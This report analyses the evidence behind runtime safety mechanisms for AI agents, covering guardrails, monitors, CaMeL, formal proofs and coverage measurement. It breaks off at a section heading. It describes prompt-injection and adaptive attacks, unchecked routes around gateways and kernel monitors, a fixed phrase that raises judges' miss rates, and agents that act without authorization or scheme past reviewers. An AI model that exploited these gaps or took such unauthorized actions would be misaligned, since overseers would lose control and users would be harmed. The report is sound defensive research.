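# Evidence standards for papers proposing runtime safety mechanisms for AI agents

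## Runtime safety mechanisms and what it means to say one works

A runtime safety mechanism is a component that inspects, blocks, rewrites or reports what an AI agent reads or does while the agent runs. It is separate from the agent's model, so a developer can usually add one without retraining the model. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task by choosing actions, such as searching a mailbox, running a command or paying a bill, and reading the result of each before choosing the next. These actions have effects outside the conversation, and some, such as deleting a database, are irreversible. Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have released such mechanisms, and university groups have proposed many more. Each proposal comes with evidence that the mechanism works, but the meaning of "works" varies considerably between papers.

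### One tool call, from request to effect

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request containing the name of the mail-search tool and some search terms. The model cannot run the tool itself, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, so the harness runs the search, adds the emails to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back. The model then requests that an email be sent, and the harness sends it. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer. The trace of the run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

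A runtime safety mechanism can run its check at three points. It can examine the emails after the search returns them and before the model reads them, the request to send an email before the harness carries it out, or the trace after the run ends. As an example of the third, IT Brief Australia reports that an LLM reviews each session of OpenAI's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of its end and refers suspicious sessions to people. A check this late can't stop the email from being sent, but it is easier to install. The detector in *DriftNet* (2026) needs only a recorded trace and its context, so it can serve any agent whose owner logs the tool calls, although it doesn't block any actions.

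Papers use overlapping names for these components. In this report, a guardrail checks an input, an output or a proposed action and allows or blocks it. A monitor watches an agent's activity and raises alarms during or after a run. A firewall filters what passes between the agent and its tools, removing or rewriting suspect content.

A mechanism can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect. A gateway (a proxy between the harness and the tool servers) receives the full content of the requests that pass through it, but a script that the agent runs can bypass the gateway by opening its own network connection. A sensor in the operating system's kernel observes nearly every action but records none of the content. Coverage is the share of an agent's consequential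 actions that a mechanism examines. An error rate measured at the gateway excludes any actions that bypassed it.

### The main designs

The design that takes the least compute is a small classifier that labels text. Meta trained such classifiers on a large corpus of attacks for the second version of *Prompt Guard*. An experiment in *RAISED* (2026) applied one of them, with 86 million parameters, to every new tool result and replaced any result whose safety score fell below 0.5 with a short notice to the agent. In the email task, the agent would lose the poisoned message and any legitimate messages that the same search returned.

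An LLM reviewer works more like a human approver. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, and approves or refuses the action. OpenAI used a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to finish the task and may treat approval as another obstacle. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the reviewer, which refused 7.

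Rules trade that flexibility for predictability. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. Anyone can read such a rule and see what it will do, but someone has to write both the rule and the code that decides who counts as family.

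A content-rewriting firewall is meant to keep the useful part of a suspect message. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put one LLM on each side of the tool. The Minimizer strips information the user's task does not need from outgoing requests, and the Sanitizer removes suspected instructions from the tool's output before the agent reads it. The Minimizer sometimes removed details that the task required, a kind of failure that simple blocking cannot cause.

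FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, restricts the flow of data instead of trying to recognize attacks. It labels every piece of data by how secret it is and how far it should be trusted. An email from an outsider gets a low-trust label, and so does any conversation that contains it. While that label applies, a fixed policy bars the agent from consequential actions, such as emailing an external address. Applied strictly, this policy would block a lot of legitimate work, so FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable that the agent passes along without reading. When the agent needs information from that text, a second LLM with no access to tools extracts it in a fixed format.

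Products often combine designs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the coding agent Claude Code in which a detector scans tool results for planted instructions and an LLM reviewer judges the riskier actions.

### The harms they are meant to stop

In indirect prompt injection, a third party tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in a web page, file or message that it will read. In misuse, the user has harmful aims, such as getting the agent to help with a crime. An overeager action is one the agent takes to help the user but without the user's authorization. In an example from Anthropic, an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

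Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about injection. The distinction matters for evidence because each harm leaves different signs. An injection detector looks for planted text, but an overeager agent can do damage without having read any. The reviewers in Codex and in auto mode check whether the user authorized the action. That check suits overeagerness but offers little protection against a user who authorizes something harmful. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which could write a request that looks innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor. They also report detection separately for synthetic overeager actions (90.3%) and synthetic injections (99.3%), a difference that a single average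 would have hidden.

One experiment shows how large the gap can get. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested one layered guardrail on two benchmarks. AgentHarm tests agents that receive requests for help with crime. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace, chat service, bank and travel agency in which some tool results carry an attacker's instructions. The guardrail caught all 176 harmful AgentHarm scenarios but only 4 of the injections for AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals. It did poorly on AgentDojo because many of its rules looked for dangerous shell commands, while the attackers there want bank transfers and emails. A general-purpose LLM with no special rules did about equally well on both benchmarks (62.7% and 59.3%). The guardrail's low score therefore reflects unfamiliar tools as much as an unfamiliar harm, but in either case the AgentHarm score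 alone would have badly misled a reader.

### Measuring errors and usefulness

Papers commonly score a mechanism by sorting its verdicts into four categories. In this invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the mechanism lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Some papers report the complement, 80%, under the name recall or true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the mechanism blocks, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, but a user notices the column of blocked actions, where 19 of the 59 blocks, about a third, were needless. That fraction grows as dangerous actions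 become rarer.

If a mechanism blocks 2% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a task with 20 harmless actions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one needless block. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, one detector flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. How much a needless block disrupts a task depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so a needless block typically leads to one retry.

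Three further measures apply to whole tasks. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the protected agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share it completes while an attack is present. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack. When each task contains a planted instruction, it completes 70 and obeys the attacker in 5. The three figures are then 80%, 70% and 5%.

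Authors define utility under attack differently. Debenedetti and colleagues require that the agent solve the task and that the attack leave no side effects, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues count any task that the agent solves with the injection present. An agent that sends a manager the requested summary but also leaks the mailbox succeeds only under the second definition.

Attack success rate also differs from the false negative rate because it measures the model and the mechanism together. If the model ignores the planted instruction, the attack fails and the mechanism looks effective even though it stopped nothing. In tests that Anthropic commissioned for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks on its latest models succeeded on average 0.09% of the time with no added safeguards, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

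A mechanism that blocks every action would stop all 50 dangerous actions in the table, so its false negative rate would be 0%. The attack success rate would also be 0%, because the agent could never carry out an attacker's instruction. But the mechanism would also block all 950 harmless actions, and benign utility would fall to whatever the model can manage without tools. Some real mechanisms have a milder version of this problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a detector on AgentDojo that cut the attack success rate from about 58% to 8% but also cut benign utility from 83% to 41%.

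Reporting attack and utility figures side by side shows whether a mechanism reduces successful attacks by making the agent less useful. Another option is to count only the tasks that the agent completes both correctly and safely, a measure that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the safe success rate in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. Their survey includes a study of customer-service agents in which a mechanism blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes.

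### What a claim of protection contains

The claim that a guardrail blocks 95% of attacks cannot be checked without a threat model, which states who or what may cause harm, what they know, what they can change and how often they may try. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the adversary can tamper with data from untrusted sources. Their guarantees therefore do not extend to a tampered tool description. In *AgentTrust*, a guardrail for shell commands and other tool calls, Yang (2026) focuses mainly on accidents by an overeager agent and on disguised commands, and rules out an attacker who already controls the software that runs the agent. Both threat models are reasonable, but results under one are weak evidence of how well a mechanism would work under the other.

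The claim should also specify the model, the tools and the kind of work. One detector in *Passing the Test You Trained On* flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 66.9% of the harmless tool results in a customer-service benchmark. An evaluation on emails alone would have made it look nearly free of false alarms.

Auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions, and Anthropic says that whether this is acceptable depends on the alternative. It is a large improvement over an agent with no checks, but probably worse than a person who reads every command carefully. Few people read that carefully. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. A paper that compares its mechanism with human approval should specify whether the comparison is with a careful reviewer or a typical one.

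The last element is the outcome, which may be a verdict, an attacker achieving their goal, or actual damage. A fuller claim might be that, when nobody is attacking, a coding agent with this guardrail destroys users' data in fewer sessions than the same agent with users approving each command. This claim is narrower than the 95% figure but much more useful.

### Three claims that need different evidence

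The claim that a mechanism "detects these cases" is about a fixed collection of examples. To support it, researchers need reliably labeled examples of dangerous and harmless actions, preferably ones the designers never saw. They also need to report how often the mechanism misses dangerous actions and how often it flags harmless ones.

A mechanism that resists attackers must withstand someone who can see a refusal and try again, so tests on a fixed collection of attacks cannot establish that it does. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any one specific attack but is still not robust. The evidence has to come from adaptive attacks, which testers design or adjust against the particular mechanism, and the results mean little unless the paper reports how many attempts the testers had.

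The claim that a mechanism "reduces harm in use" is about what happens after people install it. The evidence for this claim is a comparison of the damage done in real work with and without the mechanism. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a separate test for each of the three claims: the dangerous command shown to testers, a set of injection attacks from an outside company, and a review of harm in real sessions. The outside company had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model rather than auto mode, so that test is weaker evidence that auto mode resists attacks than it first appears.

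A good result on one claim does not establish the others. A mechanism may prevent a lot of damage even if a determined attacker can beat it, provided most of the damage comes from overeager agents. Users may also switch off a mechanism that no attacker can beat, and it then gives them no protection. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who grew tired of approving routine commands and moved to a mode with no enforced restrictions.

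## What kinds of evidence published proposals offer

Most published proposals offer evidence that a mechanism detects dangerous actions in a fixed set of cases. Few test the mechanism against an attacker who adapts to it, and fewer measure harm in real work. Three literature reviews from 2026 suggest this pattern, but each selected papers for a different purpose, and none counted how many proposals for runtime mechanisms use each kind of evidence.

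### What the reviews counted

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases for work on agent security published since 2022 and kept 66 studies. It then analyzed the 22 that carried out a concrete attack on an agent, described it in enough detail and released some of their code, prompts or data. Seven of the 22 included an experiment with a defense. Because the 22 are studies of attacks, and many had no mechanism to test, this count doesn't measure how often proposed mechanisms go untested. Baek and colleagues also warn that it doesn't measure the quality of the defense experiments or describe the whole field.

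Sixteen of the 22 studies tested agents that work alone, as did ten of the 11 benchmarks in the review. These counts overlap, since ten of the benchmarks come from studies among the 22. Even so, there seems to be little evidence about mechanisms that protect groups of agents passing messages to one another. The review also found that studies use "attack success rate" for quite different outcomes, so two mechanisms that each cut the rate to 5% may have prevented very different things. For example, AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, while one study of multi-agent systems counted altered answers to multiple-choice questions.

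Dantas and colleagues reviewed a narrower field, the specification, verification and enforcement of safety rules for agents' plans. Their May 2026 search yielded 38 studies, of which only ten concerned enforcement, the category that includes most runtime mechanisms. They rated 12 of the 38 at high risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and six at low risk; the other six made no empirical claim to rate. Typical reasons for a high-risk rating were limited testing in a single domain, claims of effectiveness without numbers, and LLM judges with no ground truth to check them against. The low-risk studies were all large benchmark papers, which measure how agents behave but do not propose a way to protect them. Of six enforcement systems, only AgentSpec had a reported figure for the delay it adds.

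The same review graded nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a medical scale for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Two were rated Moderate and seven Very Low, the lowest grade. One of the seven was the claim that runtime rules achieve perfect compliance in closed domains, which rests on two studies. Another was the finding that customer-service agents rarely finished tasks safely and correctly even when most unsafe actions were blocked, which comes from one study on one benchmark, without confidence intervals. If anything, the grades are generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, the top grade, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

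A repeat of the search in September returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found ten eligible papers that the first search had missed even though they were already available, including GuardAgent, in which one agent supervises another. The proportions are therefore a rough guide to the quality of this literature.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) retrieved 1,634 records and kept 116 papers, 18 of them on defenses. Chu reports that most evaluations of defenses use a fixed attack strategy and that most omit the false positive rate, but gives no count for either finding. Chu also classified all the papers alone.

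Chu is probably right about attackers. Dantas and colleagues tabulated the kinds of threat that seven verification and enforcement systems had been tested on, and marked only Meta's LlamaFirewall as explicitly evaluated against adversaries. But Chu's method largely excluded vendor advisories, conference talks and red-team reports. Companies often describe their deployed mechanisms outside academic papers, so the survey may make testing on live systems look rarer than it is. Some gaps are also closing. None of Chu's ten benchmarks tested attacks that carry over into later sessions, but Baek and colleagues include a newer benchmark, AgentLAB, that plants malicious memories in one phase and exploits them in another.

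### Six proposals from 2026

AgentTrust, the guardrail for shell commands and other tool calls, relies mainly on written rules. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) takes a similar approach for agents on a developer's own computer, with rules that allow an action, deny it or ask the user. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that manage cloud servers. The agent must submit a justification with each request, and the layer checks the request against written policy and the justification against the actual state of the servers. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) covers agents that write their own tools and keeps permissions separate from tools, so that a new tool brings no new permissions.

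The other two proposals come from companies. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that keeps Uber's customer-facing agents to their intended job. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard, a commercial product, with three competitors.

These six are illustrations and not a representative sample, so the table cannot show how common each gap is.

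| Proposal | Claim | Test | Who built the test set | Adaptive attack on the mechanism | False positives | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's AgentTrust | Stops dangerous tool calls, including disguised ones | 930 written scenarios | Yang | No, disguised commands fixed in advance | 2.3% and 2.1% on the two sets | No |
| Aravind's AgentWall | Enforces a policy on local agents | 14 scripted checks | Aravind | No | No rate, one over-strict denial | No |
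| He and Yu's Sovereign Agentic Loops | Stops unsafe requests before they run | 10,000 simulated requests | He and Yu | No | No rate | No |
| Zhang's Agent libOS | New tools bring no new permissions | 33 scripted tasks and 42 runs with a real model | Zhang | No, planted instructions fixed in advance | 0 of 119 | No |
| Pal and colleagues' Persona Guardrail | Keeps agents to their intended job | A new benchmark, PAGE, and production use | Pal and colleagues | Simulated attacks help refine the rules | "Very low" in production | Yes |
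| Li and colleagues' DKnownAI Guard | Outperforms three competitors | 1,018 text samples | Public datasets, relabeled by Li and colleagues | No | 16 of 166 (9.6%) | No |

Persona Guardrail is the only one of the six with evidence from live use, but its threat model is narrow. Pal and colleagues consider a malicious customer who can only talk to the agent, and exclude instructions planted in documents or tools. The rate of wrongly approved interactions was 4.7% with their guardrail and 25.0% with a general-purpose LLM guardrail.

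### Authors who write their own tests

Authors wrote their own test cases for five of the six proposals and decided the labels for the sixth. The main problem is that someone who didn't think of an attack when writing the rules is unlikely to think of it when writing the tests.

He and Yu's control layer blocked all 2,500 unsafe requests in the test. Of these, 2,325 broke a written policy, and the other 175 came with a justification that contradicted the facts, such as a claim that servers were overheating when their temperature was normal. The layer checks only for these two problems, so it would allow a harmful request that breaks no written policy and has a true justification. The perfect score therefore means that the test set contained no such request. He and Yu don't state a false positive rate, but they mention that all 7,500 harmless requests ran, which implies a rate of zero.

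Aravind's 14 checks follow AgentWall's default policy. For example, the policy denies access to stored credentials, and two of the checks try to read them. Two others test a usage limit and the reloading of the policy file, neither of which involves judging whether an action is dangerous. The reported accuracy of 92.9% is one error in 14 checks.

Yang acknowledges this problem, calling it "self-refereeing," and took some steps against it. After using 300 scenarios to develop AgentTrust's rules, Yang froze the rules and wrote 630 more scenarios covering tools that the first set had left out. But when the new scenarios exposed missing rules, Yang added those rules and scored the patched version on the same scenarios. The resulting 96.7% accuracy therefore does not measure performance on unseen cases, as the paper acknowledges. Yang also measured how much rules fitted to a test can inflate a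 score. Four optional rules match the made-up attacker websites that appear in some scenarios. AgentTrust scored 97.0% on the first set with these rules and 95.0% without them, and Yang reports the lower figure as the main result.

Labels can affect a ranking as much as the choice of test cases. Yang alone labeled the 300 scenarios as "allow," "warn" or "block." AgentTrust matched 95.0% of those labels, while DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose LLM with a short safety prompt, matched 82.3%. DeepSeek-V3 let through fewer of the dangerous actions (2.3% against 5.4%) but flagged more of the harmless ones (7.5% against 2.3%). These two kinds of error account for only about 13 of DeepSeek-V3's 53 mistakes. The other 40 or so were disagreements involving intermediate verdicts, such as whether an action deserved a warning. A second labeler might have judged those cases differently, and AgentTrust's lead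 could then have been much smaller.

Self-written tests are still useful for checking that a mechanism does what its designer intended. Zhang ran the same 33 scripted tasks on the full system and on versions with one part removed. None of the full system's 119 effects went beyond the agent's permissions, compared with 2 of 121 when the separation between different agents' memory was removed. This is decent evidence that the separation works as intended, but Zhang notes that the figures "do not estimate open-world agent risk."

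### When the authors sell the product

Li and colleagues, who work for Beijing Caizhi Tech, compared the company's DKnownAI Guard with Lakera Guard, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, and ranked it first. They drew their 1,018 samples at random from eight public datasets, which is better than writing the samples themselves. However, everything in those datasets was labeled harmful, so Li and colleagues relabeled each sample, judging 852 harmful and 166 harmless.

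| | DKnownAI Guard | Lakera Guard | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful samples blocked (of 852) | 822 | 812 | 743 | 715 |
| Harmless samples allowed (of 166) | 150 | 145 | 149 | 142 |

DKnownAI Guard's lead over the runner-up is ten samples in the first row and one in the second. Labeling a few samples differently could have changed which product came first, and Li and colleagues don't report how many people labeled the samples or how often they agreed. The researchers also decided what counted as a block for each product. Any severity above zero counted for one of Microsoft's two checks, but Lakera Guard's detections counted only when it reported high confidence. A looser threshold might have raised Lakera Guard's score in the first row and lowered it in the second.

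None of this shows that the authors favored their own product, and its lead over Microsoft's on harmful samples is too large to be due to a few labels. But they judged every borderline case themselves, and their employer stood to benefit from the result. The comparison is also weaker evidence about agents than the paper's title suggests, because each test was a single piece of text and no agent ran.

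Less obvious competing interests are common in the other papers. The prototype that He and Yu tested came from OpenKedge, the organization they both belong to. Pal and colleagues evaluated their employer's guardrail, and Yang offers commercial licenses for AgentTrust.

### Why authors test this way

A paper about a new threat may have no public test to use, and the people who noticed the threat are the obvious candidates to write one. Pal and colleagues describe PAGE as the first benchmark that systematically tests guardrails for agents with a specific job. Such a guardrail has to handle both attacks and harmless requests that fall outside the job, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice.

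Live traffic is even harder to obtain. Because Uber operates the agents, it could run Persona Guardrail in shadow mode, in which a mechanism records its verdicts on real requests but blocks nothing. Independent researchers such as Yang have no customer sessions to test on. Yang worked instead from published incident reports, public records of agent activity and security checklists. Companies also share little of what they know. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an audit of 30 deployed agents cited by He and Yu, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

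These reasons justify writing new cases, but not having one person write, label and score them all. Yang's code repository already describes how outside labelers could check a sample of the labels, and a colleague who hasn't seen the rules could write some of the cases with little effort. The reasons are also weaker when a public test exists. Aravind lists prompt injection among the risks that AgentWall reduces, but none of the 14 checks involves an agent reading planted instructions, even though AgentDojo had been public since 2024.

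## Proofs, design guarantees and checks of coverage

A test on written cases shows how a mechanism handles those cases. Some designs support the stronger claim that no text an attacker writes can cause certain actions, because the software has no path from that text to those actions. The evidence for this claim is the design and its assumptions rather than a detection rate.

### How CaMeL limits untrusted data

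The usual example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. A privileged LLM, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends a fixed subject and message to that address.
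2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, which the privileged LLM never reads.
3. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted because it came from the email.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the recipient. If the user's policies don't already trust the address, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

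CaMeL takes the split between two LLMs from an earlier design by Willison. In that design, planted instructions could make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address, and the message would go there. CaMeL's tags and policies prevent this.

Suppose the email contains instructions to forward the whole mailbox. The program has no forwarding step, and the email can't add one. The email can't change the subject or the message either, because the program fixed both in advance. It can influence only the address, which the policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this design in a small programming language and proves more generally that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that passes a test for being trusted.

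The argument assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the interpreter works correctly, that every source has the right label and that the policies forbid the right things. Labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a user who is tricked into pasting hostile text into the request. CaMeL would then trust that text.

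Some harms remain even if every assumption holds. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL is not designed to prevent. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels that leak private data indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error that reveals something about the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes the problem partly to Python, whose error handling makes strong guarantees about information flow difficult. CaMeL also does little to prevent overeager actions. A plan that deletes too many files comes from the trusted LLM, so it carries no untrusted tags, and only a specific policy against such deletions would stop it.

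Other tasks require an agent to choose its actions based on untrusted data, such as adding an event to a calendar if an email is a meeting request. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions. This is weak protection if users approve out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they let a dangerous command through.

### Which rules a runtime check can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a runtime check could enforce perfectly if it must allow or block each action beforehand and cannot undo it afterward. A rule can be enforced this way only if any violation becomes definite at some point in the run and the check can store enough information to detect that point.

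A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, because the check can keep a running total. A rule against sending anything after the user revokes access also meets them. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not, because there is no confirmation yet when the agent proposes the payment. If the check allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it may stop an agent that was about to confirm.

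A mechanism can get around this limit by checking the whole plan in advance. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) convert CaMeL's program into a model of its possible paths and check every path before anything runs. CaMeLoT can therefore require that a security agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. It caught all seven plans that the researchers wrote to break such rules, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They expected that gap because they chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT confirms only that the plan includes the final step, not that the step will succeed.

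Ray's result assumes that the check gets correct answers to any factual questions it depends on. The amount of a transfer is easy to read, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes a judge, usually an LLM, and judges make mistakes. A developer can calibrate the judge on known violations, choosing a threshold strict enough to keep the expected share of unsafe runs below a target, δ. This works only if the violations in use resemble those in the calibration set. If an attacker can also alter the text that the judge reads, Ray proves a weaker bound:

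expected share of unsafe runs ≤ min{1, δ + H × η̄(ρ)}

Here H is the number of actions in a run, ρ is how much the attacker can alter what the judge reads, and η̄(ρ) is the most that such changes can add to the judge's miss rate. With a 5% target and 20 actions, an attacker who can add one percentage point to the miss rate raises the bound to 25%. One who can add five points raises it to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

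Ray measured effects much larger than five points. Adding one fixed 16-token phrase to the judges' input raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 points for eight of 11 judges. The test used a single threshold and short instructions rather than real tool calls, but a determined attacker would try more than one phrase.

Calibration can also meet its target by setting a judge to block everything, as happened with all 23 judges at a target miss rate of 5%. The main reason is probably sample size, because Ray had 35 violations and calibrated on half of them at a time, while this method needs at least 19 examples to certify a 5% miss rate. In a separate test with a live agent, Ray's stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of tool calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. When Ray compared 389 pairs of runs with and without this gate, five attacks succeeded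 only with the gate, because a refusal changes what the agent does next.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

Some recent systems come with computer-checked proofs, often written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean so that they can prove properties such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file." Such a proof rules out mistakes in the policy's logic that tests could easily miss.

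A proof applies only to what the developers modeled. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memory, has machine-checked theorems, but it gives only a written argument that the Lean model matches the system it describes. The verified core of *Agenra* (2026) confirms that a required approval exists, but not that the reviewer was right to give it.

The action that runs may also differ from the one the mechanism approved. According to *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a tool call passes through the harness, a wrapper, an interpreter and the operating system, and any of these can change it. The paper cites a count of 3,864 bug reports for three coding agents, 25.0% of which involved problems with running commands. Tether avoids some of this problem because it enforces policies on observed effects, such as a network connection that a script opens.

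### Measuring coverage

Claims of full coverage are sometimes wrong. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which proposes a gate inside the operating system, claimed that 123 paths were "100% mediated." The author later measured 59 paths, found that only 43 went through a check, and withdrew the claim.

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to make such measurements routine. They worked out which of their 15 routes from decision to effect a control could check from each of seven positions. A basic gateway can check one route, the harness's own permission system can check five, and a control in the operating system's kernel can check 13. Even when combined, controls outside the kernel leave five routes unchecked, including background processes that outlive the call that started them.

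They then tested real controls and a setup with no control. Each run replayed the same 15 actions without an LLM while a separate kernel sensor recorded what happened. They compared the control's log with the sensor's record to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network filter. The one kernel control they tested, ActPlane, performed far below the limit for its position. It checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some of the kernel's activity.

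The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the route-by-route results come from analysis rather than measurement. The number of routes checked is a poor guide to the share of actions covered, since an agent might do most of its work through one unchecked route. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control's decision was wrong.

A developer can also close the unchecked routes. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the operating system lets tools reach the network only through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the network, so the mistake is easy to notice. This covers emails, payments and other actions that need the network, but changes to local files need a further restriction.

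### When a detector's result never reaches the decision

A safety mechanism can send an action to the right detector and still fail to block it. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, a detector correctly matched forbidden text, but the software never passed the match to the part that decides whether to block. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases of evidence failing to reach a monitor or the decision that depended on it, across 11 groups of projects. Fourteen of these cases affected enforcement, such as blocking an output or pausing a tool call for human approval.

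For each case, Liao compared the software immediately before and after a public fix. The test placed a harmless marker only in the part of the data that the fix concerned, then checked whether it reached the monitor and, where relevant, whether the right action followed. A case counted if the older version failed and the fixed version passed. In some older versions, the relevant data was in a field that the monitor didn't read. In others, a new type of input, such as images, bypassed a monitor built for text. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary software tests passed despite the fault. A benchmark that calls the detector directly would miss the NeMo fault too.

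Software updates are a plausible cause of these faults, since eight cases involved newly supported types of input. However, Liao shows only a failing version and its repair, not that any of the monitors had worked earlier. The study also doesn't estimate how common these faults are. Liao confirmed none in a random batch of 55 code changes and one in a later search of 300. Still, the cases are a good reason to report the software version with any coverage result and repeat the test after an update.

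### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a design-based defense, against an adaptive attack made for it. Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. Ordinary code applies the rules, but an LLM writes them for each task and can loosen them after reading tool results. The attack targeted this LLM by presenting the malicious action as a harmless part of the task.

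The agent and the rule writer both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The test combined eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every injection for that environment. Narisetty and colleagues ran it three times, and the table gives the averages.

| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
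| Attack success, chat service | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workplace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack but greatly reduced utility. The 2.6% result for the adaptive attack may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense, because Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. The mean also obscures a rise in banking from 1.9% to 3.7%, which is larger than either figure's standard deviation. The workplace tasks provide no evidence about Progent, because no attack succeeded there even without it.

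The three runs agreed, with standard deviations of 0.3 percentage points for the 4.2% figure and 0.04 for the 2.6% figure. All three used the same tasks and the same attack, so they show that the result is reproducible, but not that a different attack would fail. Progent's creators had reported similar success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model. Neither group is neutral, since Progent's creators were testing their own system, and Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same kind of design.

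### Are guarantees worth the cost?

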